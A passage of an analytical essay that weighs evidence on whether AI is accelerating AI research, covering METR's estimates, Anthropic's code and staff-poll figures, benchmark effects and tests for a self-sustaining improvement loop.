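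Surveys can't easily fill the gap. METR (2026) ran one that spring and called surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. It asked separately how much faster AI made people and how much more value they produced. The answers can differ a lot, because someone who uses AI to write ten programs in a day may have needed only one of them. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated, and METR later thought it had found such an acceleration.

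The amount of code people write is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this implied researchers were getting more than twice as much done. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's day. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could only double the other work, and so could use only twice as much code. The eightfold growth therefore suggests that extra code is useful beyond that fixed proportion. In a more flexible model, where research output is the square root of code times the square root of other work, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

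Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but the economists who studied GitHub found that AI tends to write wordy code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One reader replied to Kwa that AI let his own team test product ideas with less effort, but they found good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail, though quicker failures still save time.

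*My picture of the present in AI*, a post published before Mythos was announced, gave a lower outside estimate. It put the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and later at about 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Estimate | What it covers | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Measured speed on programming tasks | 0.84 |
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | Speed of research engineering | About 1.6 |
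| Kwa, July 2026 | Researchers' output, inferred from code | More than 2 |
| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | Staff's own productivity | About 12 |
| METR, November 2026 | Pace of Anthropic's progress, from all causes | About 2 (1.3 to 3 possible) |

### A jump, a benchmark effect or a loop?

Even if Anthropic's progress has accelerated, the cause could be a one-off. Todd suggested that Anthropic might have increased computing power by an unusual amount for Mythos Preview, which would have brought future progress forward without changing the long-run pace. He also warned that the result could be a fluke. He estimated that the model's 80% time horizon should be about six hours and advised watching whether it reached that. METR's estimate was three hours, so Mythos was a smaller leap on this measure than he had expected.

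Another possible cause is a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, but the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Performance made a one-off jump when these models appeared, then improved two to three times as fast as before. Several other curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate. People invented reasoning models, so a steeper trend that began with them is not by itself evidence that AI is improving AI.

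*METR Time Horizons* gives another reason why such a trend might flatten. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. While this takes up 1% of a company's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%, but once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This counts against the explanation for the period after October 2025, but outsiders can't check the figures behind the finding.

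A single jump also fits METR's results poorly. Suppose a company's cumulative research doubles every year, and new tools suddenly double the value of each hour of work but never improve again. Progress is at first twice as fast as the old rate, but it falls to 1.33 times the old rate after a year and 1.14 times after two, because the company has used up easier discoveries sooner. These ratios are the same for any value of the returns parameter. For the pace to average 1.9 times the old rate over a whole year, the tools would have had to make research about 2.7 times as productive overnight, and by the end of the year the pace would have fallen to about 1.5 times the old rate.

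Anthropic's estimates instead rose as it added newer models. Mowshowitz reports that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, while METR arrived at 1.9 with still newer models included. He grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the trend, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The three estimates share much of their data, and 1.5 was only a minimum, so the rise is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent measurements. The estimates still make several improvements, or a growing contribution from AI, more likely than one lucky jump.

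The measures could be misleading. Companies want high scores, and they may be getting better at training for the kinds of tasks in the AECI. Robin Hanson gave this as one of his reasons for doubting the acceleration. Such training would explain how scores could rise so quickly while OpenAI's models still struggled with 15-minute research tasks, but not why Anthropic's researchers also reported that AI was speeding up their work, unless they were mistaken.

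The three explanations can all be true at once. Most likely, better training methods sped up progress in 2025, the benchmarks exaggerate that progress somewhat, and AI's help has been growing since.

### Faster is not yet self-sustaining

If steady progress counted against a near-term explosion, METR's report has to count in favour of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pace of progress at a leading company has a 50% chance of doubling by late 2026 if an explosion will begin by 2030, and a 20% chance if it won't. Observing that doubling would raise a 20% estimate of an explosion by 2030 to about 38%. Someone who doubts METR's evidence should raise their estimate by less.

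The increase stops well short of certainty because a company can double its pace without a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic has not held its staff and computing power constant while AI improves. METR measured the speed of progress, which doesn't show whether the returns parameter is above 1 or what would happen if the money stopped growing.

The rival explanations make different predictions, so later measurements could separate them:

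| Explanation | What we would expect in 2027 |
|---|---|
| One-time jump | The pace drifts back towards the old rate |
| Benchmark effect | Scores keep rising quickly, but AI gets little better at real research |
| Larger budgets | The pace rises and falls with spending on staff and chips |
| Strengthening loop | Each new model speeds up research more than the last, even with fixed staff and chips |

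A randomised trial could test the last prediction. A company could give some teams last year's model and others the new one, with the same computing power for experiments, and compare how much their research improved the next system. Developers who refuse to work without AI might agree to this. The trial would measure how much extra research each generation of AI provides, which a comparison between AI and no AI does not. The company would also have to measure how much harder the next improvement had become, and repeat the trial over several generations to see whether AI's contribution was growing faster than the difficulty.

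OpenAI's research-task figures would be more useful if the company published them regularly and described how the tasks had changed. If the unaided horizon stayed near 15 minutes through 2027, the speed of research would probably still depend mainly on people, whatever the benchmark scores. If it rose to several days, Naam's best evidence against a runaway loop would no longer hold. Similar figures from Google, Meta and others would show whether Anthropic is a special case.

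Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests also measuring the generation time, the length of one cycle of improvement. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models within about four months, but the gaps between them are not generation times. Its researchers must have begun preparing each model well before the previous one was ready to help, so an improvement in one model may not have affected the research until two or three models later.
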